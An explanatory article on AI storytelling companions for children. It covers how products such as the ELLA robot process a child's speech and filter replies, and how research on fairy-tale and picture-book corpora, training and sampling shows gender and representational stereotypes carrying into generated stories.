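# AI storytelling companions for children and the biases they inherit from training data

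## How a children's storytelling companion works

A storytelling companion is an app, speaker or toy that tells or invents stories in conversation with a child. A story generator is simpler and writes a finished story from one request, usually a parent's. Recent companions run on language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting what comes next in a very large amount of text. People wrote most of that text, and human stories contain stereotypes, which are beliefs that members of a group share certain traits, roles or interests (for example, that girls are gentle or that inventors are men). How easily a stereotype passes from an old story into a new one depends partly on how engineers build the product.

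In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a small storytelling robot of the same name in the homes of ten children aged four to six, for eight days each. In one session, the robot greeted a four-year-old they call Sarah and offered her a story about the beach. Sarah asked twice, "Did you say beaches?" She told the robot that the beach was cute, tried to make a request while it was talking, and then listened to a story about Tessa and a tall sandcastle. When asked whether she had liked it, she said yes, but she wanted the next one to be about "a mermaid, a black mermaid, and its me!"

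ELLA had no way to grant that request, for reasons that become clear on following her words through the machine.

### From the child's voice to the robot's

A microphone feeds a speech recogniser, which transcribes the child's speech as she talks. A second program detects when she has finished. ELLA waits up to ten seconds for the child to start speaking. Once she has started, 1.5 seconds of silence ends her turn, or half a second if a detector classes her sentence as complete. Timing matters because an early prototype took about ten seconds to reply, and children talked over it or lost interest.

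The language model gets the transcript, so a speech recognition error can change the story. *Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a character called Lion becoming "a liar" until the child objected. With ELLA, recognition errors sometimes ended the session just when a child had asked for another story, and one boy concluded that the robot "doesn't want to talk to me." *Interactive Storytelling for Children* (Chubb, Missaoui and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers build many recognisers around adult speech, while children stretch syllables, skip words and punctuate oddly. Accents and dialects add further variation, so a companion may well serve some children worse than others even before a story starts.

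ELLA sends the transcript to GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI, which returns a teaching strategy, a few short sentences to speak, and a facial expression and gesture from a fixed set. Two stages of training shape the model's behaviour. In pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text, which can include narrative corpora, collections of stories that developers use to train or test language models. Post-training then adjusts how it behaves, for example towards politeness or caution. ELLA's developers took general-purpose models that were already trained and gave them instructions, which is a common way to build these systems. Li and Xu (2023), in *Designing a Realistic Peer-like Embodied Conversational Agent for Supporting Children's Storytelling*, warned that such off-the-shelf models "may generate inappropriate responses or biased information" because they have not been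 optimised for children.

Developers guide the model with standing instructions, a block of text that it receives along with the child's words but that the child never hears. *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for iCub, a humanoid robot from the Italian Institute of Technology. They specify a simple story for a child of six to eight, in three steps of at most 15 words each, without words like "cartoon" or "sticker". In *Mathemyths*, Zhang, Jeon and colleagues (2024) had to repeat their specific instructions at every turn because the model sometimes failed to follow earlier ones as the conversation went on.

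ELLA's story-writing instructions call for 200 words, a conflict and its resolution, short sentences, a warm tone, and at least three uses of a word the parents want the child to learn. They also forbid making the child a character, which rules out Sarah's "its me". Such instructions set length, vocabulary and tone. The iCub instructions leave open who the hero is and who needs rescuing, so the model fills in whatever its training has made likely.

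Before playing a live reply, ELLA passes it through a content filter, which blocks unsuitable requests or replies. The filter is Llama Guard, a separate model that checks for unsafe text. If it finds any, the system prompts the model that wrote the reply for a new one. A speech synthesiser then reads the approved sentences aloud, playing the first chunk of audio while the rest is still arriving.

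### What a filter misses

Filters and safety checks look for problems in individual pieces of text. *StoryEcho* (2026), a system that tells preschoolers stories about foods they refuse to eat, checks the text and picture requests against a set of safety requirements before the child sees anything. The safety test in *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) counted outputs with insults, disgust and body-shaming. The same paper calls for safety evaluation that goes beyond general toxicity.

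Representational bias is a systematic difference in how often, or in what roles, groups appear in stories. Suppose a companion tells a hundred stories, and in ninety of them a boy finds the treasure while his sister waits at home. Each story could be kind, calm and suited to bedtime, so a filter that checks them one at a time would pass them all.

In The Bookseller's *With AI for kids collaboration is key*, the researcher Natalia Kucirkova describes asking ChatGPT for a bedtime story about herself, for a four-year-old boy. The story opened with "a sweet and curious girl" in a cozy little town. It is impossible to tell from one story whether "sweet" is a stereotype here. To find out, we would need to compare how often the word describes the main character across many stories about girls and many about boys.

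Chubb and colleagues note that a developer can remove the profanity from training text and still have a dataset full of gender bias. They add that reducing this bias in a conversational system is possible, but ruling out every form of stereotyping is much harder.

### How much the machine invents

The room for bias depends heavily on how much of the story exists before the child sits down.

Companions at one end of the range use a fixed script or library of replies. Zhang and colleagues describe an early plush rabbit that moved its ears while a child told it a story and played a scripted follow-up question when the child paused. Other researchers have called this kind of exchange "pseudo-conversation" because the dialogue follows a set path whatever the child says. A scripted toy can reproduce its scriptwriter's sexism, and it delivers the same lines to every child who owns one, but a publisher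 can read all of those lines before the toy goes on sale. Some systems instead pick replies from a large stock. Reading every reply in advance is a weaker safeguard for these systems because a harmless reply can take on another meaning in a different conversation.

A companion can also ask questions about an existing story. StoryBuddy does this, with parents and an AI system sharing the questioning, and ELLA mostly works this way too. GPT-5 wrote ELLA's 320 stories and three questions for each ahead of time, and the researchers read all of them before the robots were deployed. When Sarah asked for the mermaid, her next story that day had already been written. During a session, ELLA's model generated only its responses to the child, including two follow-up questions for each of two prepared questions.

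This leaves much less room for bias. The cast and plot stay fixed long enough for someone to check them, so what can still vary is which character the follow-ups dwell on and which answers earn praise. However, the researchers were checking for safety and suitability, which is different from checking who does what across all 320 stories. Stereotypes can also come from the themes that families request. Parents chose ELLA's themes from their children's interests, and the examples that Antony and colleagues list include Rapunzel and dance for two of the girls, Iron Man and trucks for two of the boys, and Minecraft for another girl. Ten children with one theme each are too few to generalize about families, but the examples show that a lopsided set of stories may not come from the model alone.

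Open-ended generation leaves the most decisions to the model. In Mathemyths, the child chooses a character, a name and a setting. GPT-4 then praises each thing the child adds, continues the story using two mathematical terms such as "half" or "equal", explains them, and asks what should happen next. Google's software recognises the child's speech, and ElevenLabs supplies the system's voice. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 35 children aged four to eight, some of whom made up stories with the system and others with a trained research assistant. The two groups learned a comparable amount of mathematical language.

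Nobody can read the story in advance because the model generates it as the child listens. At every turn, the model may add a friend, a villain, a job or a motive. The evaluators who compared GPT-4's stories with human-written ones rated preference, creativity, mathematical content and readability, but not which characters appeared or what they did.

Scripts make bias easier to find, but they also make gaps permanent. A fixed library without a black mermaid will never produce one, however carefully its publisher has removed the offensive material. An open-ended companion could have given Sarah one, since it lets a child fill such gaps herself, provided that she thinks to ask and the speech recogniser transcribes her words correctly.

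### AI Fan Along

Chubb and colleagues had to choose among these designs in 2020, when they spent three months working with a digital agency on AI Fan Along, a prototype for children aged 9 to 14. After an episode of a favourite television programme, the child would talk to its characters by voice, go over what had happened, and offer predictions and suggestions for the next episode. The developers hoped this would build social, literary and empathetic understanding.

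The team planned to test the tool with children, interview the children and parents, and analyze the transcripts. Because of the pandemic, no children tested it, and the team instead reviewed the technical and ethical literature and wrote two working papers. The project produced reasoned recommendations but no evidence of how an eleven-year-old would respond to the tool.

Ethical concerns guided the choice of design from the start. The developers saw potential harm in using voice technology to place a child inside a story, and the tool would have recorded children in their homes, which raised questions of consent and privacy. Hand-written rules give designers tight control over the replies, but they fail when a child goes off topic, which the team expected to happen. Models trained on large sets of human conversations handle these changes of topic better but give designers less control. The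 team knew of research in which such models still produced toxic text after developers had filtered profanity from the training data and trained them further on suitable material.

The team favoured combining a trained model, tied to the personas of particular characters, with hand-written rules and repeated safety tests. To avoid the biases a model picks up from data, they suggested task-oriented dialogue, meaning conversation that sticks to a defined job.

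That suggestion is only half convincing. People write the rules for a task-oriented dialogue, and people have stereotypes too, but the constraint makes it possible to inspect the result. The hybrid loses some of that advantage, because the persona model would be improvising as characters whom a scriptwriter has already made brave, silly or pretty. The team did ask designers to consider at every stage how bias might have entered, and to look well beyond the choice of voice.

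### What families use

Some toys now on sale are among the more open-ended companions. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, describes AI toys as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices that connect to the internet to simulate conversation, answer questions and tell stories. Gabbo, a cuddly toy that Cambridge researchers tested with three- to five-year-olds, contains a voice-activated chatbot from OpenAI, according to Nation News' *Researchers want tighter rules for AI toys for children* (2026).

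Nearly half of American parents of children up to age eight have bought an AI toy or considered buying one, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026). Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) gives the figure as 49% of 1,004 parents. In the same survey, Common Sense Media found that only 19% of parents with children aged five to eight, and 12% of those with younger children, already owned one. The survey did not count general voice assistants such as Alexa.

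In Britain, BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports that 50% of 1,000 parents had bought their child an AI toy or learning device. BSI, the national standards body, counted tablets among the devices and included children up to 16, so the title overstates how many children have AI toys. The survey also found that 54% of the parents were likely to let a child play with such a toy unsupervised, which may be more worrying because no adult would then hear the stories.

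Older children also use general-purpose AI themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 81% of American children aged 9 to 12 use AI in some form. Of those users, 74% make things with it, but the question grouped stories with images, videos, music and apps. *AI and Parenting*, Lurie Children's April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents, found that 81% had used AI for some parenting task. The five most common uses were health information, meal planning, behaviour advice, homework and craft activities. None of these figures isolates storytelling, so they give only a loose upper bound on how many families have AI tell their children stories.

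Online generators of children's books have spread rapidly over the past two years, according to Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* (2026). Google launched its Storybook feature in August 2025. A parent describes a story, and the Gemini app produces a ten-page book with pictures and narration, in any of more than 45 languages (Yawili, *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app*, 2025). The parent can check the book before the child reads it, which isn't possible with a talking toy's replies.

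One of Google's sample requests is for a story to teach "a 7-year-old boy" to be kind to his little brother. Another, in Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025), is for a book that explains a parent's career to "my 2 and 4 yo daughters". Both requests give the model the child's sex before it starts writing.

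## What children's story collections contain

Companies rarely publish a full list of the books used to train a language model, so outsiders can't count the heroes and heroines in them. They can, however, study story collections that researchers have assembled. Some of these collections are used to train or test reading and conversation systems for children. Others are used only for research, but they contain the kind of writing that larger models have probably also learned from.

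### The Children's Book Test

*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, which was built at Facebook's AI research lab from 108 children's books. It tests whether a language model uses the wider story to predict a word, or only the few words just before it. The researchers cut the books into passages of 21 sentences, removed a word from the last sentence, and had the model pick it from ten candidates. Ninety-eight of the books supplied 669,343 questions for training, and the other ten were for checking and testing the models.

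One example comes from a story about a new teacher called Esther. Mr Baxter warns her that a Mr Cropper opposed hiring her because he thinks women can't keep order. Baxter adds that a man might be able to whip the older boys, but she couldn't. Cropper then drives her home and is charming, and Esther decides that "Mr. ___" had exaggerated, where the missing name is Baxter. The passage doesn't necessarily endorse the prejudice it describes, and the writer may well have been on Esther's side. But training a model to predict this text rewards it as much for reproducing Cropper's opinion of women teachers as for reproducing Esther's doubts.

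Bailey, Patel and Gurari (2021) report in *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents* that the 108 books date from 1820 to 1922 and that 46% appeared before 1900.

The reason is copyright. Hill and colleagues took the books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library run by volunteers, whose books are mostly out of copyright in the United States. In 2015 that generally meant books published before 1923, because Congress had extended older copyrights by twenty years in 1998. Since 2019 the cut-off has moved forward one year each January, and books published through 1930 are now out of copyright.

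Copyright gives researchers a strong reason to use old books if they want others to be able to download and check their corpus. Lewis, Borkenhagen and colleagues (2021) assembled the full text of 247 popular picture books, many of them recent, for *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, but could not release it because of copyright. Large general-purpose models also learn from newer text, so the tilt toward old books probably matters most for small models and research systems that depend on free collections.

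### Books, films or recorded talk

Hill and colleagues designed their corpus to test how models use context, not to teach a machine to chat with children. Bailey and colleagues compared three sources to find out which a developer should use for that purpose.

Books are plentiful, easy to collect, and written in words and sentences that children can follow. However, most of the text is narration rather than speech, and books for older children spend more time on scenes and motives than on dialogue. The dialogue reflects how adults think children talk, and in the free collections those adults are often Victorian. Old books also contain outdated language and harmful norms. Bailey and colleagues would use books as a supplement or a starting point. Their objection to narration matters less for a storytelling companion, which has to narrate, than for a conversational tutor, but their objection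 to old norms applies equally to both.

Film dialogue is written to be heard, and in recent films it is closer to how people talk now. But adults wrote those lines too, and the film industry has its own stereotypes. More than two-thirds of the 25 highest-grossing children's films from 2004 to 2016 emphasised thin female bodies and muscular male ones, according to an analysis cited by Bailey and colleagues. Films show body shape mostly through images, so their scripts would contain less of this stereotype.

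Recordings of real children are considered the ideal source of training data. The speech is authentic, and developers can choose to record children who are missing from films. But the work is slow and expensive. Someone has to bring at least two children together, let them play or learn something, and then work out what they said, which is hard when the children are still learning to pronounce words. If researchers recruit only children who live nearby or share their own background, they make one group's way of talking the norm.

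Loss of privacy is the other major drawback. Parents and children need to know what the researchers will record and store, and why. Continuous recording at home would produce the most training data but would also be the most intrusive. American rules limit the personal information that apps and websites may collect from children, but Bailey and colleagues note that companies often get round them. They also describe a home device that misheard a private conversation as a command and sent a recording of it to someone else.

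The evidence gives little support to Bailey and colleagues' hope that recorded talk would take a system beyond the stereotypes of popular media. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured more than 65 million words of child and adult conversation, books, films and television, and found gender stereotypes consistently across all of these sources. *Kids and Girls* (2025) found that parents convey a male default when they talk to children, treating male as the standard case and female as the exception. Recording children with little adult interference, as Bailey and colleagues suggest, would leave out the parents' remarks but not whatever the children had already picked up from them.

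### What happens to fairy-tale characters

Fairy tales are an obvious choice for a children's corpus because they are old, free and popular. FairytaleQA, a collection of 278 tales from Project Gutenberg, was compiled to train systems that ask and answer questions about a story, as StoryBuddy does with parents.

*Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares what happens to male and female characters in this collection. The study's software turns each character's part in a tale into a chain of events. In the invented line "The princess washed the shirt, and then the troll bit her," the princess's chain would be washing the shirt and then being bitten.

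1. BookNLP, a program for analysing fiction, finds the characters and links pronouns to them, so "the princess" and "her" count as one person.
2. The software infers each character's gender from pronouns and from words such as "princess". The troll stays "unknown" unless the story calls it "he" or "she".
3. A language-analysis tool called AllenNLP finds each verb with its subject and object. The princess is the agent of "wash", because she does it, and the patient of "bite", because it happens to her.
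4. A filter removes verbs that add little to the plot. It favours verbs that are unusually frequent in the story at hand.
5. ECONET, a model that judges time order, works out which of any two events came first. A ranking step then puts all of a character's events in order, here washing and then being bitten.
6. A dictionary sorts the verbs into types. "Wash" and "sweep" are cleaning, and "bite" and "stab" are bodily harm. The team rewrote much of this dictionary because an existing one, VerbNet, had put "harm" in the same group as "comfort" and "delight".

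Human annotators checked 188 sentences from 11 of the stories. The software identified a character's gender correctly 97% of the time and the character's role in the event 87% of the time, but it matched human judgments of which events mattered to the plot only 73% of the time. It also fails to connect "the girl" with "Cinderella", so it misses some of Cinderella's events.

Counting events alone would be misleading because the tales contain many more male characters than female ones. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, covers 624 tales with 4,405 male and 2,125 female characters. The verb "marry" came up more often per female character, even though its total was higher for male characters (223) than for female ones (195).

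An odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no difference between two groups, corrects for this. Suppose each of those marriages belongs to a different character. Then 195 female characters marry and 1,930 don't, so their odds of marrying are 195/1,930, or about 0.101. For male characters the odds are 223/4,182, or about 0.053. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, so a female character's odds of marrying are nearly twice a male character's.

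Both research teams applied the same idea to events instead of characters. For example, they compared how often "marry" came up among all the things women did with how often it came up among all the things men did. Toro Isaza and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples from their 278 stories, with repeats allowed, to check how much each ratio depended on a few stories. They treated a difference as statistically significant if the resulting 95% range did not include 1.

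Male characters accounted for 69% of the 33,577 events in the analysis, so a system that learns to ask questions from these tales is likely to ask mostly about what male characters did. Of the 257 combinations of event type and role that were common enough to test, 14% leaned significantly towards male characters and 11% towards female ones. Grooming, cleaning and cooking leaned towards female characters, with odds ratios of 5.0, 3.9 and 2.9, while killing leaned towards male characters, with an odds ratio of 6.6.

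Two results went against the stereotype. Male characters were more likely to help others, often by supporting their mothers or joining someone's quest. Female characters were far more likely to defy authority (odds ratio 6.7), because many tales about girls begin with a daughter who disobeys her parents.

The more extreme ratios call for some caution. The whole collection contains only 21 events of defying authority, and the 95% range for that ratio runs from 2.2 to 24.4. The ratio of 8.5 for men in battle is based on 14 events. The printed figures for male characters also seem to contain an error, since the estimate for being tempted (8.5) lies outside its printed range (3.0 to 7.9). The ratios for domestic work and killing are more reliable because they are based on 536 and 273 events.

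The order of events shows gender differences that counting single verbs misses. Getting, giving or losing a possession was about equally common for both genders. But it was much more likely to come right after cleaning for female characters, and more likely to come right before or after wounding or killing for male characters. This may mean that heroines earn their rewards by cleaning and heroes by fighting. The evidence is tentative, because three-quarters of the event pairs in the analysis occurred 11 times or fewer.

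Zhou and colleagues looked at morality as well as events. They used a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (roughly, purity), and a dictionary that scores words on each concern. For example, "kill" has a care score of 0.4 because human annotators linked it to care or harm 40% of the time. Sentences about female characters scored higher on care, loyalty and sanctity, while those about male characters scored higher on fairness and authority.

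These moral differences are statistically significant but tiny. The average care score was 0.1109 for female characters and 0.1090 for male ones. When the researchers scored only the verbs for events, only the loyalty gap remained of the five.

The verbs most typical of female characters include "spin", "comb", "bake", "lament" and "blush", while those most typical of male characters include "shoot", "hit", "destroy" and "appoint". Before weddings, female characters tend to weep and male characters tend to kill. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a standard dictionary of agency, meaning how far a character acts and achieves, gives "bake" a positive score. A developer who checked only that girls were active would therefore pass a collection in which they did nothing but kitchen work.

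The two studies agree on the broad pattern, but they are probably not independent. Both collections come from Project Gutenberg, and each has 28 Chinese and 24 Native American tales, so they are likely to share many stories. Neither collection is a fair sample of the world's folklore. FairytaleQA has 84 Scandinavian and 45 Celtic tales, but just one from India and two from sub-Saharan Africa. Zhou and colleagues tried to relate gender bias to national culture, but had only seven cultures to compare. They gave Native American tales the cultural scores of the modern United States, a choice they admit is hard to defend.

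### What has changed in newer books

Female protagonists are now almost as common as male ones in new children's books. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) examined 3,280 books published between 1960 and 2020, each with a single male or female protagonist. The proportion of male protagonists fell over that period. There were 1.22 male protagonists for every female one in the last decade of the period, and 1.12 (about 53% male) in the last five years.

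The pace of change is less certain because the trend depends partly on which books researchers sample. Casey and colleagues cite an earlier study of 5,618 books that found the ratio was already about 1.2 to 1 in the 1990s. They also left out 2,801 books with more than one central character, and girls may be more or less common in those.

Across the sixty years, fiction about humans was close to balanced, with 0.95 male protagonists for every female one. In fiction about animals, vehicles, toys and other non-human characters, the ratio was 3.09 to 1, and it did not improve significantly after 2000. Even women, who chose female protagonists more often than male ones when writing about humans, chose males more than twice as often when writing about non-human characters. This is a problem for anyone training a companion for preschoolers, because books for younger children have more non-human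 protagonists.

The imbalance also appears larger in the books that families actually read. Lewis and colleagues studied 247 books for children aged five and under, drawn from sources such as bestseller lists and a survey of caregivers. Of the 142 books whose main characters were all male or all female, 94 had male leads, almost twice as many as had female leads. One likely reason is that parents keep buying old favourites such as *Curious George* and *Harry the Dirty Dog*, while Casey and colleagues counted each title once however many children read it. Lewis told the Association for Psychological Science that she saw "hints of historical change", with more female leads and more leads of no obvious gender in newer books.

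A collection with equal numbers of male and female characters could still contain gender stereotypes. Lewis and colleagues had 152 adults read some of the books in full and describe the characters. The readers were more than twice as likely to call male characters "playful" or "fun", and more than twice as likely to call female characters "caring" or "quiet".

The team then measured the text itself instead of adults' opinions of it. They used software that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and checked whether words such as "she" and "daughter" lay closer to family words than to career words. The books showed three of the four stereotypes tested, linking women with family, language and art, and men with careers and maths. They did not link women with good and men with bad. The three links were stronger than in a sample of adult fiction of the same size. Their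 exact strength is uncertain because the corpus has only about 200,000 words, but the results give little support to the idea that modern picture books are an unbiased alternative to old fairy tales.

*Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books* (2026) reviews research finding that illustrators often draw female characters as young and slender, in pink, lace and bows, and male characters as rugged, in dark, simple clothes. In one respect, though, pictures do better than the text. *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2021; revised 2023) reports a software analysis of the pictures and text of 1,130 award-winning American children's books. Some had won or been runners-up for the Newbery or Caldecott, the oldest and best-known awards, and others had received awards for books about particular groups, such as African Americans or people with disabilities.

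Gendered words include pronouns, first names and terms such as "queen". In every group of books except those honoured for highlighting women and girls, only 34% to 45% of these words were female. The share has risen slowly over the decades but is still below half. Female faces, by contrast, made up 39% to 51% of faces in the Newbery and Caldecott books throughout the period. Adukia and colleagues suggest that some authors and illustrators add girls to the pictures without giving them much to do in the story.

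Characters' skin tones have become more varied over time, but the Newbery and Caldecott books of the 2010s had about the same mix of tones as the books honoured for diversity had in the 1970s. More than 90% of the famous people mentioned in the Newbery and Caldecott books are white, and about 90% are male. The share of Black people has moved closer to their share of the American population in the last three decades, while Latino people remain underrepresented. The data on skin tone are probably more reliable than the data on the race of drawn characters, because the software measures colour directly but has to estimate race from a face.

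Newbery and Caldecott books sell over five times as many copies per title as other children's books, and the books honoured for diversity cost 22% more on average. A developer who picks the best-known modern titles will therefore get the less varied part of the market. A text-only corpus will also omit the pictures, where girls are more visible.

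## How a language model picks up patterns from stories

Take the sentence opening "The inventor put down the spanner, and then". Suppose that in a collection of stories, openings like this one continue with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time. (Real stories allow many other next words, but two are enough to show what happens.)

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then checks which word the author used and adjusts the model to make that word slightly more likely in similar contexts. The adjustments aim to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the author's word. If the model gives "he" 0.7 and "she" 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 each time the author wrote "he" and 1.20 each time it was "she".

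The average penalty over the whole collection is 0.61. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would average 0.69, and one that exaggerated the skew to 0.9 and 0.1 would average 0.76. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so training pushes the model towards a 70:30 split. Training corrects an even-handed guess about inventors in the same way that it corrects a grammatical mistake.

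The model also has to continue openings it has never seen, which it can do because it treats words from similar contexts alike. If "inventor" appears in much the same sentences as "engineer" and "wizard", a tendency to use "he" can spread to all three, even in stories unlike any in the collection.

### How the choice of words can exaggerate a skew

The model only supplies probabilities. A separate step, called sampling, picks the word, and developers can adjust it with a setting called temperature, or T. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

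new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the power is 2, so the software squares both numbers and gets 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives about 0.84 and 0.16.

| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| close to 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

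A developer who lowers the temperature to make a toy more predictable may not expect this to also make its characters less varied. If 70 of the 100 inventors in a story collection are men, a companion trained on it can produce stories in which 84 of every 100 inventors are men, or all of them, without any further training.

In experiments, sampling settings such as temperature have usually had a small effect on the gender of the people and characters a model writes about. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, collected more than three million responses about 220 occupations from OLMo, a family of open language models built by the Allen Institute for AI. The sampling settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the models wrote about women. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, also found that temperature had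 no major effect on the gender of animal characters.

But neither team moved the temperature very far. Thaler and colleagues' lowest setting was 0.7, which would raise our 0.70 only to 0.77. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) went down to 0.2 with a newer OLMo model and found a clearer effect. Each rise of about 0.3 in temperature multiplied the odds that a character was a woman by 0.71. The formula predicts such a fall wherever a model already leans towards women. Temperature probably matters little near the usual settings, but it could matter a lot in a product that sets it close to zero.

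### Early evidence from word associations and GPT-3

Before chatbots became common, researchers showed that word prediction can pick up stereotypes. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, the 2021 study of child and adult language, used fastText, a much simpler program than a modern language model. FastText learns by predicting a missing word from its neighbours, such as "dog" in "the brown dog wagged its tail". Like the software that Lewis and colleagues used on picture books, it places words from similar contexts close together.

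The psychologists trained fastText separately on seven collections of text and scored how strongly each one linked women with home and men with work. A score of zero meant no stereotype. They repeated this with arts and science, reading and maths, and good and bad in place of home and work.

The average score across all seven collections was 0.57. It was 0.76 for 98 old books from the Children's Book Test and 0.61 for the speech of children whose average age was about three. The difference between child and adult language was not statistically significant. Film and television scripts had the lowest scores, 0.27 for children's programmes and 0.32 for adults', and neither was clearly above zero. Parents' speech to children did not link women with home, perhaps because mothers in these recordings often talked about going to work. The individual scores have wide margins of error, though, and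 fastText cannot generate stories.

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) tested whether similar patterns appear in finished stories. They took sentences about main characters from 402 contemporary works of fiction, leaving out any that contained "he" or "she". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continued each sentence five times at a temperature of 0.9, producing more than 100,000 stories. The researchers compared these stories with what the novelists had written after the same sentences.

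Male characters outnumbered female ones in both the novels and GPT-3's stories. Stories about women dealt more with family, emotions and body parts, while stories about men dealt more with politics, war, sport and crime. Across 50 topics, the gender gaps in GPT-3's stories closely followed those in the novels, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Part of this could reflect the openings, since a novelist may introduce a general and a grandmother differently. Lucy and Bamman therefore looked at cases where GPT-3 made the same character a man in one story and a woman in another. One opening, from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, describes a character called Douloti who understood some things and not others. In one continuation, Douloti is a man who doesn't care to understand and is satisfied with the facts, and in another, a woman who notices that a nun feels sympathy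 for someone.

In 7,334 of these paired stories, which had identical openings, the gap on the family topic was 0.7 percentage points, about half the 1.4 in the full set. So GPT-3 still linked "she" with family life, but this doesn't prove that the pronoun came first and changed the plot. The model may sometimes have started writing about family life and then used "she".

Openings with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret", led to more intellectual characters, but openings with powerful verbs did not lead to more powerful ones. Women tended to score higher than men on intellect, against the stereotype. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), a later comparison of human stories with ones from GPT-3.5, found instead that female protagonists in both sets had weaker associations with intellect, stronger associations with appearance, and less control over events. GPT-3.5's stories also varied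 less than the human ones on several of these measures.

### How far "inherit" is the right word

The best evidence of where a language model learned a pattern comes from open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training text and save copies of the model at different points in training. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so a resemblance between novels and GPT-3's stories doesn't show where the model learned the pattern they share.

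Thaler and colleagues searched Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo model, for the same 220 occupations. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of them. On average, the gender split for an occupation was 25 percentage points from even, as in 75:25. In the output of the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet post-trained, the average distance was 35 points. The model had learned the skew and apparently enlarged it. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers counted words within sentences in Dolma but across whole responses from the model, and they discarded responses that mentioned both genders.

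In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this process using more than 780 copies of various models saved during training. They measured which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, for example that Italy is full of "lazy" people or "diligent" ones. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preferences had no relation to the training text at the very start, but from 2,000 training steps onward they were consistently stronger for word pairs that often occurred together in that text.

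Models inherit biases from their training text, but the text doesn't fully determine them. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that had the same design and training text and differed only in their random starting values. Their overall bias scores were within four percentage points of each other, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. Removing Reddit posts from the training text also had uneven effects, bringing gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moving race scores in opposite directions.

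Post-training complicates the picture further. Gadhia and colleagues had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write short narratives about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The versions were the base model and the model after each of three stages of post-training:

- After training on example answers, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model.
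- After training on pairs of better and worse answers, they were 2.77 times as high.
- After training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, they were 3.14 times as high.

Women became more common, but men and women still tended to have different jobs. The odds of being a woman were 8 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

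The example answers don't explain the shift. They contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and where they mention these occupations, the person is usually a man. Some of the first jump may come from the test, because the base model can't follow instructions and needed a differently worded prompt. The three later versions shared a prompt, but their margins of error overlap heavily, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall increase.

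Other studies also found that post-training changes a model's surface behaviour more than its underlying associations. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that instruction training reduced bias somewhat, but that the biases of the base and trained models remained almost perfectly correlated (above 0.98). *SPAGBias* (2026), which studied links between gender and places, found that an untuned Llama 3 model associated every public space tested with men. The tuned version associated some of them with women instead, but neither version was close to neutral.

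A model can therefore reasonably be said to inherit associations in pretraining. Saying that a storytelling companion inherits the biases of the stories it was trained on is less accurate, because chance, post-training and sampling can all strengthen, hide or reverse what the model first learned.

### When one model's stories train another

Developers increasingly use stories written by models as training data. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. They wanted to know how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could do so when trained on these stories, whereas much larger models trained on ordinary text often rambled.

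The main difficulty was that the two GPT models kept producing similar stories, even at a high temperature, so Eldan and Li required each story to include three random words from a list of about 1,500. One request included "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" but did not specify a character. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who loved to decorate her room "with pretty things".

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports phrase counts from a tenth of the collection. "Once upon a time" appeared in 59% of stories, "a little girl named" in 16.5% and "a little boy named" in 5.8%. These phrases don't capture every main character, but they suggest that more of the stories are about girls than boys, the reverse of the fairy-tale collections. Including more girls did not necessarily make the stories less stereotyped, as Lily's pretty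 things illustrate.

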